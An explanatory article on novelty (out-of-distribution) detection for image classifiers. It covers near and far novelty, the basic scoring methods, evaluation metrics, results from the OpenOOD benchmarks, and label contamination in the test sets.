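# Why novelty detectors miss inputs close to their training data

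## What a novelty detector computes and what counts as near

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its developers choose the classes and train it on labelled examples of each. The trained classifier then assigns one of those labels to every picture, whatever it shows. A network trained only on lions and tigers will label a leopard "lion" or "tiger", and it will do the same to a parked car. The usual remedy is a novelty detector, a second computation alongside the classifier that scores how unfamiliar each picture looks and raises an alarm when the score is too high. The system can then refer the picture to a person, switch to a safe state or decline to give a label.

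Researchers call images of known classes in-distribution (ID) and images of novel classes out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) uses lions and tigers as example known classes to distinguish two kinds of novelty. A leopard is near novelty because it resembles the known classes, while a car is far novelty. Detectors are much better at flagging the car than the leopard.

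A novelty detector gives each image $x$ a score $S(x)$ and raises an alarm whenever $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this formulation for its benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing detectors. Developers normally set $\lambda$ from known images alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a typical method, which is to score every reference image and set the threshold so that a chosen share of the scores, say 5%, lies above it. This fixes the rate of false alarms in advance, provided that later images of known classes resemble the reference images. It doesn't fix how many images from novel classes the detector will miss, because that depends on their scores, which nobody can check beforehand for every possible class.

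### New classes and new appearances

Showing the lion-and-tiger classifier a leopard is a semantic shift, because the class is new. In a covariate shift, the image looks different but the correct label stays the same, as when a grainy night camera photographs a lion. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog.

The formal definitions of covariate shift and semantic shift are less settled than the examples. Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for its class. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), treats covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$ and semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$, which also changes $P(X)$ because images of new classes look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, by Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), instead defines semantic shift as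 a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ with $P(X)$ unchanged. This definition is cleaner in theory, but it is hard to think of photographs that would satisfy it, since a new class such as a leopard also brings a new appearance. The survey's definition is the better guide to what goes wrong in practice. A detector receives pixels and no label, so it sees both kinds of shift as changes in appearance, and nothing in the input shows whether a change comes from a new animal or a bad camera.

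Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that whether covariate shift should raise an alarm depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies rooms, but a program that recognises furniture ought to recognise the bed. For object recognition, they want a detector to tolerate camera and compression artefacts but flag unfamiliar objects. Yang and colleagues agree that most of the field works this way, but they allow exceptions. In some medical uses, a developer may want a model to refuse every scan that departs from the training data, even if the disease is one it was trained to recognise.

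### Four basic scores

All four basic scores work on an already trained classifier. For each image, the network computes a feature vector $z$, often several hundred numbers long. Its last layer turns $z$ into $K$ numbers called logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one per known class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Two of the scores use the logits and two use the features. Several of the original papers define their scores so that higher means more familiar; the formulas below flip the sign where necessary so that higher always means more unfamiliar.

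The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. As a novelty score it is one minus the probability of the winning class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not trust the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in itself. The exponential in softmax turns a modest lead among the logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but most real digits got higher confidence, so ranking the images by confidence still separated noise from digits fairly well. MSP is still the baseline for newer scores.

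Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, started from something the softmax throws away. Add 10 to every logit and the probabilities stay exactly the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The energy score keeps the overall level (the original formula has an extra temperature setting, here equal to 1):

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

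Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary classifier training lowers the energy of training images, so a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. They compare an image from CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs in ten classes on which they trained the network, with a house number from another set, SVHN. The softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 barely distinguish the two, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Wang and colleagues suspect that energy's advantage comes from the length of the feature vector, which tends to be greater for known classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors on plant diseases, still attributes the appeal of energy to the magnitude that the softmax discards.

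The other two scores leave the logits alone and ask how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. In Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, the measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. The result is a squared distance to the closest class average, in units of the spread of the features. A step adds more to the score in a direction where images of one class vary little than in a direction where they vary a lot. The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. The full published method also changes the pixels slightly before scoring and combines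 scores from several layers of the network. With CIFAR-10 as the known images, the bare formula rejected 54.5% of house numbers while accepting 95% of the known images, and the full method rejected 96.4%. "Mahalanobis" in a table of results can therefore refer to rather different detectors.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, objected to the Gaussian clouds. They ran a statistical test of normality on the features of each class, and the features failed it. Their own score assumes no shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, $\tilde z = z / \lVert z \rVert$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector:

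$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert \tilde z - \tilde z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The nearest-neighbour score used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. Measuring distance to the fiftieth neighbour instead of the first keeps a single odd training image from making its surroundings look familiar. Scaling the features also matters, since nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on the raw features of a standard classifier. Averaged over five sets of novel images, the new score missed 29% and Mahalanobis distance missed 38%, again with 95% of known images accepted. Results varied widely between sets, though. Mahalanobis distance missed only 6% of one collection of scene photographs, where the nearest-neighbour score missed 25%, but it missed more than 83% of another, where the nearest-neighbour score missed 48%.

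### AUROC, the miss rate and a trap in the names

Two numbers usually summarise how well a novelty score works. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random novel image gets a higher score than a random known one. It is 50% for random scores and 100% for perfect separation, and it does not depend on a threshold. The miss rate at 95% acceptance is the share of novel images that pass when the threshold $\lambda$ is set so that 95% of known images pass.

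A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many novel images. Suppose the scores of known images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of novel images follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random novel score and a random known score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt 2$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Since 95% of known scores lie below 1.645, a threshold there gives a miss rate of $\Phi(1.645 - d)$. With $d = 2.5$, the AUROC is 96%, but the detector still misses 20% of novel images. With $d = 1$, it misses 74%, and its AUROC is 76%, which counts as "fair" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered with the warning that it was debatable.

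Real scores do not follow such neat curves, and one measure can improve while the other gets worse, because AUROC covers every possible threshold and the miss rate is measured at only one. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on one CIFAR-10 network, the average miss rate over six test sets fell from 51% to 33%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house numbers alone, the miss rate fell from 48% to 36% and the AUROC got slightly worse.

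Papers usually report the miss rate as FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. They differ on which group is "positive", so the name can refer to either of two reasonable measures. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, a set of novel images for testing detectors on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It treats known images as positive, so FPR@95 is the miss rate, the share of novel images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. Zhang and colleagues treat novel images as positive, so FPR@95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged as novel when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the novel ones.

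AUROC does not depend on which group is treated as positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves the probability unchanged. FPR@95 is also unchanged in the example above, but only because the two curves have equal widths. If $d$ stays at 2.5 but the novel scores have a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC becomes 87%. FPR@95 is then 33% with known images as positive and 79% with novel images as positive. The second figure is higher because catching 95% of such widely scattered novel scores requires a threshold of −0.79, which is below the average score of a known image. A reader who copies FPR@95 figures from two papers into one table without checking which group each paper treats as positive may be comparing misses with false alarms.

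### Open-set recognition and the case for related classes

A second line of research studies the same problem under the name open-set recognition. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, brought it to deep networks by replacing the softmax layer with one that can return "unknown". They argued that distance from the training data should be measured in feature space rather than pixel space, as the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores do. They also noted that an unfamiliar kind of shark may activate the network too much like the known sharks for their method to reject it.

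Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection differ mostly in how they are tested, according to Yang and colleagues. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset's classes into known and unknown, while OOD researchers train on one dataset and use quite different datasets as the unknown. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data from outside. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), also names the benchmark setup as the main difference, and Kim and colleagues treat the two problems as identical. Wang and colleagues distinguish them more sharply, saying that open-set tests measure semantic shift and OOD tests measure covariate shift. Yet when they ran methods from each field on the other's tests, those that did well on one generally did well on the other. The methods are therefore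 largely interchangeable, but the choice of test still matters, since testing with house numbers against CIFAR-10 changes the class, framing and texture all at once.

In 2019, Ahmed and Courville criticized the standard tests for novelty detectors, finding that trivial baselines did reasonably well on them. Researchers commonly trained on CIFAR-10, a set of object photographs, and tested on noise, scenes or house numbers. Low-level image statistics are enough to tell these apart from photographs of objects. Tiny ImageNet is closer to CIFAR-10 because it also consists of object photographs, but it includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. Every dataset also has quirks from the way its pictures were gathered, and a detector may be picking those up.

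Their alternative is to train on all but one class of a dataset, test on the missing class, and repeat this for each class, so that all the pictures come from the same source. For finer distinctions, they drew groups of related classes from ImageNet (12 hounds, 10 cars, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi) and held out members of each group in the same way. The practical uses they had in mind were a nature app that should pass a picture of an unrecorded species to an expert, and a diagnostic tool that should do the same with a pathology outside its training data. In both cases, the new input would differ less from the training data than a picture of a house number would.

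The argument is hard to rebut as a criticism of the older tests, but it is less convincing as a forecast of what a deployed system will meet, because it rests on plausible applications rather than a count of real encounters. The proposed sets are also small, with only 300 test images for the spiders. The paper also leaves to judgement how closely related the held-out classes have to be.

### Rival definitions of near

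Kim and colleagues call a novel class near if it shares a parent class with at least one known class. For CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, they use the parent classes that come with the dataset. For ImageNet, they use distances in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree. An advantage of this rule is that anyone can apply it without running a network, but the tree can be unreliable. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that "police dog" in WordNet is neither parent nor child of any other dog class, although most of its pictures show German shepherds. How closely two classes are related is also a poor guide to how similar they look. A dolphin looks more like a shark than a cow, although it is much more closely related to the cow.

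When a class is held out of training to serve as the novel one, "near" tends to mean "from the same collection of pictures". This removes clues from cameras and cropping, but it reveals little about how similar the classes are. In CIFAR-10, for example, trucks closely resemble the remaining cars, while frogs have little in common with any remaining class. For their CIFAR-10 tests, Zhang and colleagues use a looser rule based on content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet count as near because they too show specific objects, while digits, textures and scenes count as far.

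Appearance gets an axis of its own in Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They cross it with meaning, which gives four cases:

| | Same meaning as known images | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks similar** | in-distribution | near |
| **Looks different** | shifted | far |

"Shifted" corresponds to covariate shift. To build near test images, they trained an image generator to produce images that look like the training data but fall outside its classes. They measure visual closeness by comparing a pretrained network's activations on two images, and change of meaning by how much a group of classifiers disagree. They rightly point out that the field has no measure of nearness independent of a particular model, but their own procedure doesn't provide one either, because both of its measures depend on trained networks.

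Near could also be defined by distance in a classifier's feature space, which Wang and colleagues use to compare sets of novel images. This definition is partly circular, because a nearest-neighbour detector measures novelty by the same distance and so will miss near inputs by definition. The same leopard image could also be near for one network and far for another.

Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's 1,000 classes too diverse to group test sets by meaning without ambiguity, so they grouped them by how well detectors performed. They put SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in the far group. The result that detectors do worse on near novelty is therefore partly built into the ImageNet grouping, whereas on CIFAR-10 it is a finding. There are also independent reasons to call both ImageNet sets near. SSB-hard's classes were chosen by WordNet distance,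 and NINCO deliberately includes difficult neighbours of known classes, such as a fur seal where "sea lion" is a known class.

Defining "near" as resemblance in meaning or appearance, and measuring difficulty separately, is safer because a detector can miss inputs that don't resemble its training data at all. An all-black frame, which a broken camera might produce, is unlike any ImageNet class in both meaning and appearance. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested such frames on a ConvNeXt, a modern image network, trained only on ImageNet-1K. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the network's Mahalanobis score accepted every black frame, while its MSP score rejected them all.

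## What OpenOOD and other large benchmarks found

Before 2022, researchers who proposed a new novelty score mostly chose their own test sets. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They found that 87% used CIFAR-10, 57% used images of house numbers and only 17% used the scene photographs of Places365. Zhang and colleagues later charted the settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pairing of known and novel datasets. Some papers used test images with obvious artefacts, which a detector can spot without recognising anything in the picture.

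In *OpenOOD* (2022), Yang, Wang and colleagues set out to compare the methods on equal terms. They complained that some authors reported results only on datasets where their method did well, that scores on some tests already exceeded 99%, and that papers using the same datasets prepared the images differently. They wrote shared code for 35 methods and nine benchmarks, four for OOD detection and the rest from open-set recognition and industrial inspection.

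In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so a small lead could have been luck. They also gave the methods that train on examples of novelty the whole training set of Tiny ImageNet, which shared classes with the novel test images and included some pictures of known classes. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with images from separate classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the near AUROC of outlier exposure, one of the methods that train on such examples, then rose from 76.4% to 94.8%. Since the method was the same, most of that jump must come from the benchmark and its settings.

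### The design of OpenOOD v1.5

Version 1.5 has four known sets, each with its own near and far novelty:

| Known set | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

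MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers. iNaturalist has photographs of wild species, and OpenImage-O is a selection from Open Images, a large general collection. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, meant for researchers who lack the computing resources to train on the full set.

Zhang and colleagues wanted each near group to include a set from the same source as the known images, to limit clues from cameras and cropping. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images. For ImageNet, the same-source set is SSB-hard, the difficult part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark by Vaze and colleagues (2022). It has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Some of its images show known classes, which lowers every detector's score. NINCO, the other near set, has only 5,879 images. OpenOOD averages the AUROC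 of the two sets, so each NINCO image counts about eight times as much as an SSB-hard image.

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour score. In several earlier papers, researchers chose them by checking performance on the test images, which inflates the results. OpenOOD version 1.5 therefore sets aside validation data. The known validation data consists of 1,000 images for each CIFAR set and 5,000 for ImageNet-1K. The novel validation data consists of 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes for CIFAR, and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet-1K. The novel validation classes don't appear among the novel test classes.

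Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues built three ImageNet tests with different WordNet distances between known and unknown classes (*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, 2024). During training, they gave their networks some examples of classes to reject. Most of the algorithms then did well on new images of those same classes but poorly on classes absent from training, particularly in the harder tests.

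OpenOOD chooses detector settings using a near validation set for CIFAR but a far one, OpenImage-O, for ImageNet. The ImageNet detectors in these tables therefore have settings that suit far novelty, which could explain some of their weakness on near novelty. The published scores don't separate this effect from other causes.

Of the 40 methods, 20 are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from an already trained classifier, as all four basic scores do. Ten change how the classifier trains, four train it with outside examples of novelty, and six use data augmentation, which alters the training pictures. Two of the newer post-hoc methods, ReAct and ASH, appear often below. ReAct caps unusually large values in the feature vector before computing a score, while ASH removes the smaller values and rescales the rest.

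For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, three times per method. For ImageNet-1K they mostly used one already trained ResNet-50, so those results have no error bars. OpenOOD v1.5 also tests detectors on corrupted and restyled images of known classes. In that test, most near-OOD scores on ImageNet-1K fall by more than ten points. It also tries two large pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2.

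### Near and far scores

The table gives near and far AUROC, in percent, for six post-hoc methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
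| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH improves on MSP by 10.5 points for far novelty and 2.2 points for near novelty. This closes about 71% of the gap between MSP and a perfect score on the far sets, and 9% on the near sets. Zhang and colleagues describe near scores as roughly proportional to far scores but improving more slowly. They suspect that near novelty is harder to detect and that developers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far sets.

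"Roughly proportional" overstates the pattern in the ImageNet-1K results. Of the 18 post-hoc methods scored there besides MSP, 14 beat MSP on far novelty, but eight of those 14 are worse than MSP on near novelty. Energy is behind by only 0.1 points, which is too little to matter, but the nearest-neighbour score is behind by 4.9. A developer who picked a detector by its far score could easily choose one that is worse than MSP, the 2016 baseline, at detecting related classes.

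No method was best on every dataset. Among post-hoc methods, the best on near novelty were nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 (2.6 points above MSP), the maximum logit, which is the largest logit without the softmax, on CIFAR-100 (0.8 points), a softmax with an adjusted temperature on ImageNet-200 (0.4 points), and ASH on ImageNet-1K (2.2 points). On far novelty, the best post-hoc methods beat MSP by 2.8, 5.2, 3.8 and 10.5 points on the same datasets, in the same order. ASH, the strongest post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K, scored almost 13 points below MSP on the near sets for CIFAR-10.

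Methods that change the training give equally uneven results. RotPred, which also teaches the network to recognise how far a picture has been rotated, reaches 92.7 near and 96.6 far on CIFAR-10, better than any post-hoc method. On ImageNet-1K it gets 76.5 and 90.0. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more elaborate training may need larger networks or more time. They also attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent testing in the original papers, where a method could look strong because it was tested on only one kind of data.

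MSP scores higher on near novelty with ImageNet-200 (83.3) than with ImageNet-1K (76.0). The number of classes may not be the only cause, because the two columns also use different networks. ImageNet-200 also leaves out 800 of the known classes, including some that the novel classes resembled, so the same SSB-hard picture may be near novelty for one classifier and not for the other.

### Is near novelty harder?

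Judging by the group averages, near sets are harder to detect than far sets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not always on CIFAR-100. There, MSP scores 80.3 on the near sets and 77.8 on the far sets, and 16 of the 34 methods in the main comparison also do better on near than on far. Some of these differences are too small to matter, such as ReAct's 0.4 points, which is within the variation between training runs. MSP's difference of 2.5 points is well outside that variation, and the first version of OpenOOD found nearly the same result (80.1 near and 77.6 far) with a slightly different far group.

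The CIFAR-100 reversal comes more from weak scores on far novelty than from strong scores on near novelty. MSP, energy, ReAct and the nearest-neighbour method all score between 80.2 and 80.9 on near novelty. On far novelty, the nearest-neighbour score rises to 82.4 while the MSP score falls. So a detector that uses the logits can be worse at rejecting digits and textures than at rejecting unfamiliar objects, even when one that uses the same network's features is not.

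The near and far groups also overlap, which their averages don't show. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for each novel set, using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. MSP gets 87.2 on CIFAR-100 and 88.9 on Tiny ImageNet, the two near sets. On the far sets, it gets 88.9 on Places365, 89.9 on Textures, 91.5 on SVHN and 92.6 on MNIST. The scenes in Places365 are as hard for MSP as the objects in Tiny ImageNet, and scores rise gradually across the six sets, with no jump between near and far.

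The gaps are much larger on ImageNet, but its test sets were sorted into near and far groups by difficulty, which guaranteed a lower average in the near group. The sorting may also account for some of the slower progress on near novelty, because a test set on which newer detectors have made large gains looks easy and goes into the far group, leaving the near group with the sets on which they haven't.

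The gap between near and far novelty already appeared in the first version of OpenOOD, from 2022, which grouped the ImageNet sets by kind rather than by difficulty. The far group contained textures, digits and house numbers, and the near group contained iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and a set of species photographs. All 13 post-hoc methods with ImageNet results did better on the far group, by 16 to 26 points. This isn't a clean test of related classes, though, because ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, the same kind of network that OpenOOD tested. Version 1.5 also moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group.

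On ImageNet, the first version of OpenOOD shows that digits and textures are easier to reject than photographs of unfamiliar things. The evidence that related classes are harder to reject than unrelated ones, when both appear in ordinary photographs, comes mainly from version 1.5. The WordNet distances used to build SSB-hard provide some independent support. The size of the gap still depends on which datasets are in each group.

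Changing the near sets can also change which detector looks best, so a near-OOD ranking means little without the names of the sets. In the first version of OpenOOD, the nearest-neighbour score had the highest near AUROC on ImageNet, 80.8 against 69.3 for MSP. In version 1.5, also with a ResNet-50, it scored 71.1 against 76.0 for MSP. ImageNet-O probably explains much of this reversal, because its images were chosen for high softmax confidence, which puts MSP at a disadvantage. Other settings changed as well, so the test images may not account for all of it.

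### Scores after the first release of version 1.5

OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, went online in June 2023 with more than 35 methods. Near scores on ImageNet-1K have since risen. HyperAI's table of published results, *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood*, lists near AUROCs of 81.4 for SCALE and 84.0 for ISH, two ResNet-50 methods from the same paper. Their far scores in HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Far Ood* are 96.5 and 96.8.

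ISH beats ASH by 5.8 points on near novelty and by 1.1 on far. Near scores have therefore moved somewhat closer to far scores since ASH, partly because far scores had little room left to improve. ISH still closes only a third of the distance from MSP's score to a perfect one on near novelty, compared with 78% on far. Its FPR@95 is also much higher on near novelty (55.7%) than on far (15.6%). Two entries from one paper can't establish a record for 2026, but they show that 78.2 is out of date as a ceiling for ImageNet-trained classifiers. ASH had already reached 82.2 in OpenOOD v1.5 on a network trained with augmented images.

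Liang and colleagues' own score, LogitGap, came nine years after the MSP baseline and improves on it only slightly. It subtracts the average of the other high logits from the largest one, which takes almost no computation. The difference should be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, LogitGap reaches an AUROC of 88.0 on CIFAR-100 and 89.7 on Tiny ImageNet, about 0.8 points better than MSP on each. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, LogitGap misses 49% of the CIFAR-100 images and MSP misses 53%. Energy misses 67%, even though its AUROC is within a point of MSP's.

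### Better classifiers and different networks

Zhang and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 with two vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The transformers showed no clear advantage in detecting novelty, although they classify 81.1% and 81.6% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues had expected the more accurate networks to detect novelty better. ASH and ReAct, the two best methods on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while a variant of the Mahalanobis score did better. The researchers suspect that most post-hoc methods suit the convolutional networks on which they were developed.

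In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection*, Xiong (2025) examined models from torchvision, the software library that supplied OpenOOD's ImageNet networks. The library's second generation of models classifies ImageNet more accurately than the first but detects novelty worse, averaged over near and far sets. A team that updates to the more accurate classifier could therefore weaken its novelty detector without changing the detector's code.

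Krumpl and colleagues studied the effect of training more systematically. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight sets of novel inputs, using 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that, in their study, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images. No detector was best for every recipe. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to how well novelty detection will work only among poorly performing classifiers.

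Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied more things at once. They tested 22 scores on four known sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet). They trained a small convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, with three training methods and five runs for each combination of network and method. For each condition, they used rank tests to find the group of scores statistically tied for first place.

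On the convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit led most consistently on the novel sets nearest the training data, while scores that use the geometry of the features did best as the novel images became more distant. On the transformers, no family of scores dominated on the nearest sets, and the best scores for more distant images were those that measure how badly a few main directions in feature space reconstruct an image's features. Simple probability scores such as MSP were best at finding the classifier's own mistakes on known classes for both kinds of network.

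In this study, "near" refers to the distance between image sets as measured with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this distance to divide the novel sets into near, mid and far. All six novel sets contain scenes, textures or house numbers, and none is a collection of object classes chosen for their resemblance to the known ones, as SSB-hard is. Two of the sets are versions of LSUN, a scene collection, and one of those is the resized version that Zhang and colleagues excluded because of its artefacts. The study is good evidence that the best score depends on the network and the kind of novelty, but it provides little evidence about how well scores distinguish similar classes, such as leopards and lions.

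They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a given network without testing it on novel images. Their predictor uses eight measurements of the network's features on training data, such as how tightly each class clusters around its average. Trained on one type of convolutional network, it selected about eight of the 22 scores for each network of another type. The best score on its list came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% on near, 75% on mid and 80% on far sets. On 47 ImageNet models, however, a random list of the same length did about as well. Anyone with a large classifier therefore still has to test detectors on novel images, and has to guess what those images will be like.

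### Sorting classes by meaning

OpenOOD, like most benchmarks, treats a whole dataset as novel once the obviously shared classes are removed. Recalcati and colleagues object to this convention. Their classifier is a ResNet-50 trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, and they intend it for tagging pictures from social media. Suppose it labels a photograph of a bed "bedroom". ImageNet's label for the picture is "bed", which isn't a Places365 class, so under the usual test the detector should flag the picture as novel, even though most people would accept "bedroom" as an answer.

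They built several tests in which some ImageNet classes count as known. One group of tests uses WordNet to measure how similar each ImageNet class is to the scene types, and reclassifies 56, 90 or 140 classes as known. Another uses classes that people sorted by hand, accepting 356 of them, and adds pictures from a second scene collection. The table shows AUROC for MSP, the maximum logit and OODL, which trains a separate detector on features from one layer of the network.

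| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers as novel | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| 968 ImageNet classes as novel | 64.4 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| WordNet sorting, 140 classes accepted | 62.3 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| Hand sorting, 356 classes accepted | 69.6 | 75.9 | 67.5 |

Nearly all of the drop comes between the first two rows, before any sorting by meaning. A detector that separates house numbers from scenes almost perfectly does little better than chance when the novel images are ordinary photographs. Related classes alone don't explain this, because most ImageNet classes are objects and animals, which are not close in meaning to a type of scene. But a photograph of a dog usually has a lawn or a living room in it, which a scene classifier can recognise. The ImageNet images mix near and far novelty, and some arguably aren't novel at all.

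Sorting classes by meaning with WordNet lowered the scores, and the more classes it moved to the known side, the lower they fell. Scores should have risen if the sorting had removed the unfair cases. One reason may be that these WordNet measures follow "is a kind of" links. A bed is not a kind of bedroom, so the measures miss the relationship that motivated the sorting. Sorting by hand raised the scores of MSP and the maximum logit. It also changed the ranking, and OODL, which was best in the first three rows, came last in the fourth.

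Recalcati and colleagues are cautious about the improvement. They found that the classifier labeled most pictures of dogs as a kennel or a veterinarian's office, whatever the background, perhaps because pets are common in the training pictures for the veterinarian's office. A person sorting classes by hand may decide that dogs belong with such scenes and mark them as known. Accepting a picture of a dog in a garden then counts as correct for the detector, even though "veterinarian's office" is the wrong answer. Part of the rise from 69.8 to 75.9 may therefore come from labels that hide the network's mistakes.

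## How much of the gap comes from errors in the test sets

If a test picture labeled novel contains a known object, a detector is right to accept it, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. To measure how common such pictures are, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used as novel data for ImageNet-1K. They searched each image, including the background, for objects from any of the 1,000 known classes. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

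| Novel test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places (50 scene types from Places365) | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the SSB-hard figure could be off by about five points either way. SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near score on ImageNet, so its errors matter more than those in most other test sets.

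Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning that the novel class itself overlaps with a known one. SSB-hard has a class for rainbow lorikeets and ImageNet-1K has one for lorikeets, while Places has hayfields and ImageNet-1K has hay. The rest is incidental, meaning that an image from a novel class happens to show something from a known one. A picture labelled "table knife" also shows a plate, for example, and one from the "striped" category of Textures shows a zebra. Removing overlapping classes doesn't remove these images. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that people have to check the images by hand, because a program that could reliably filter the difficult ones would already have solved the detection problem.

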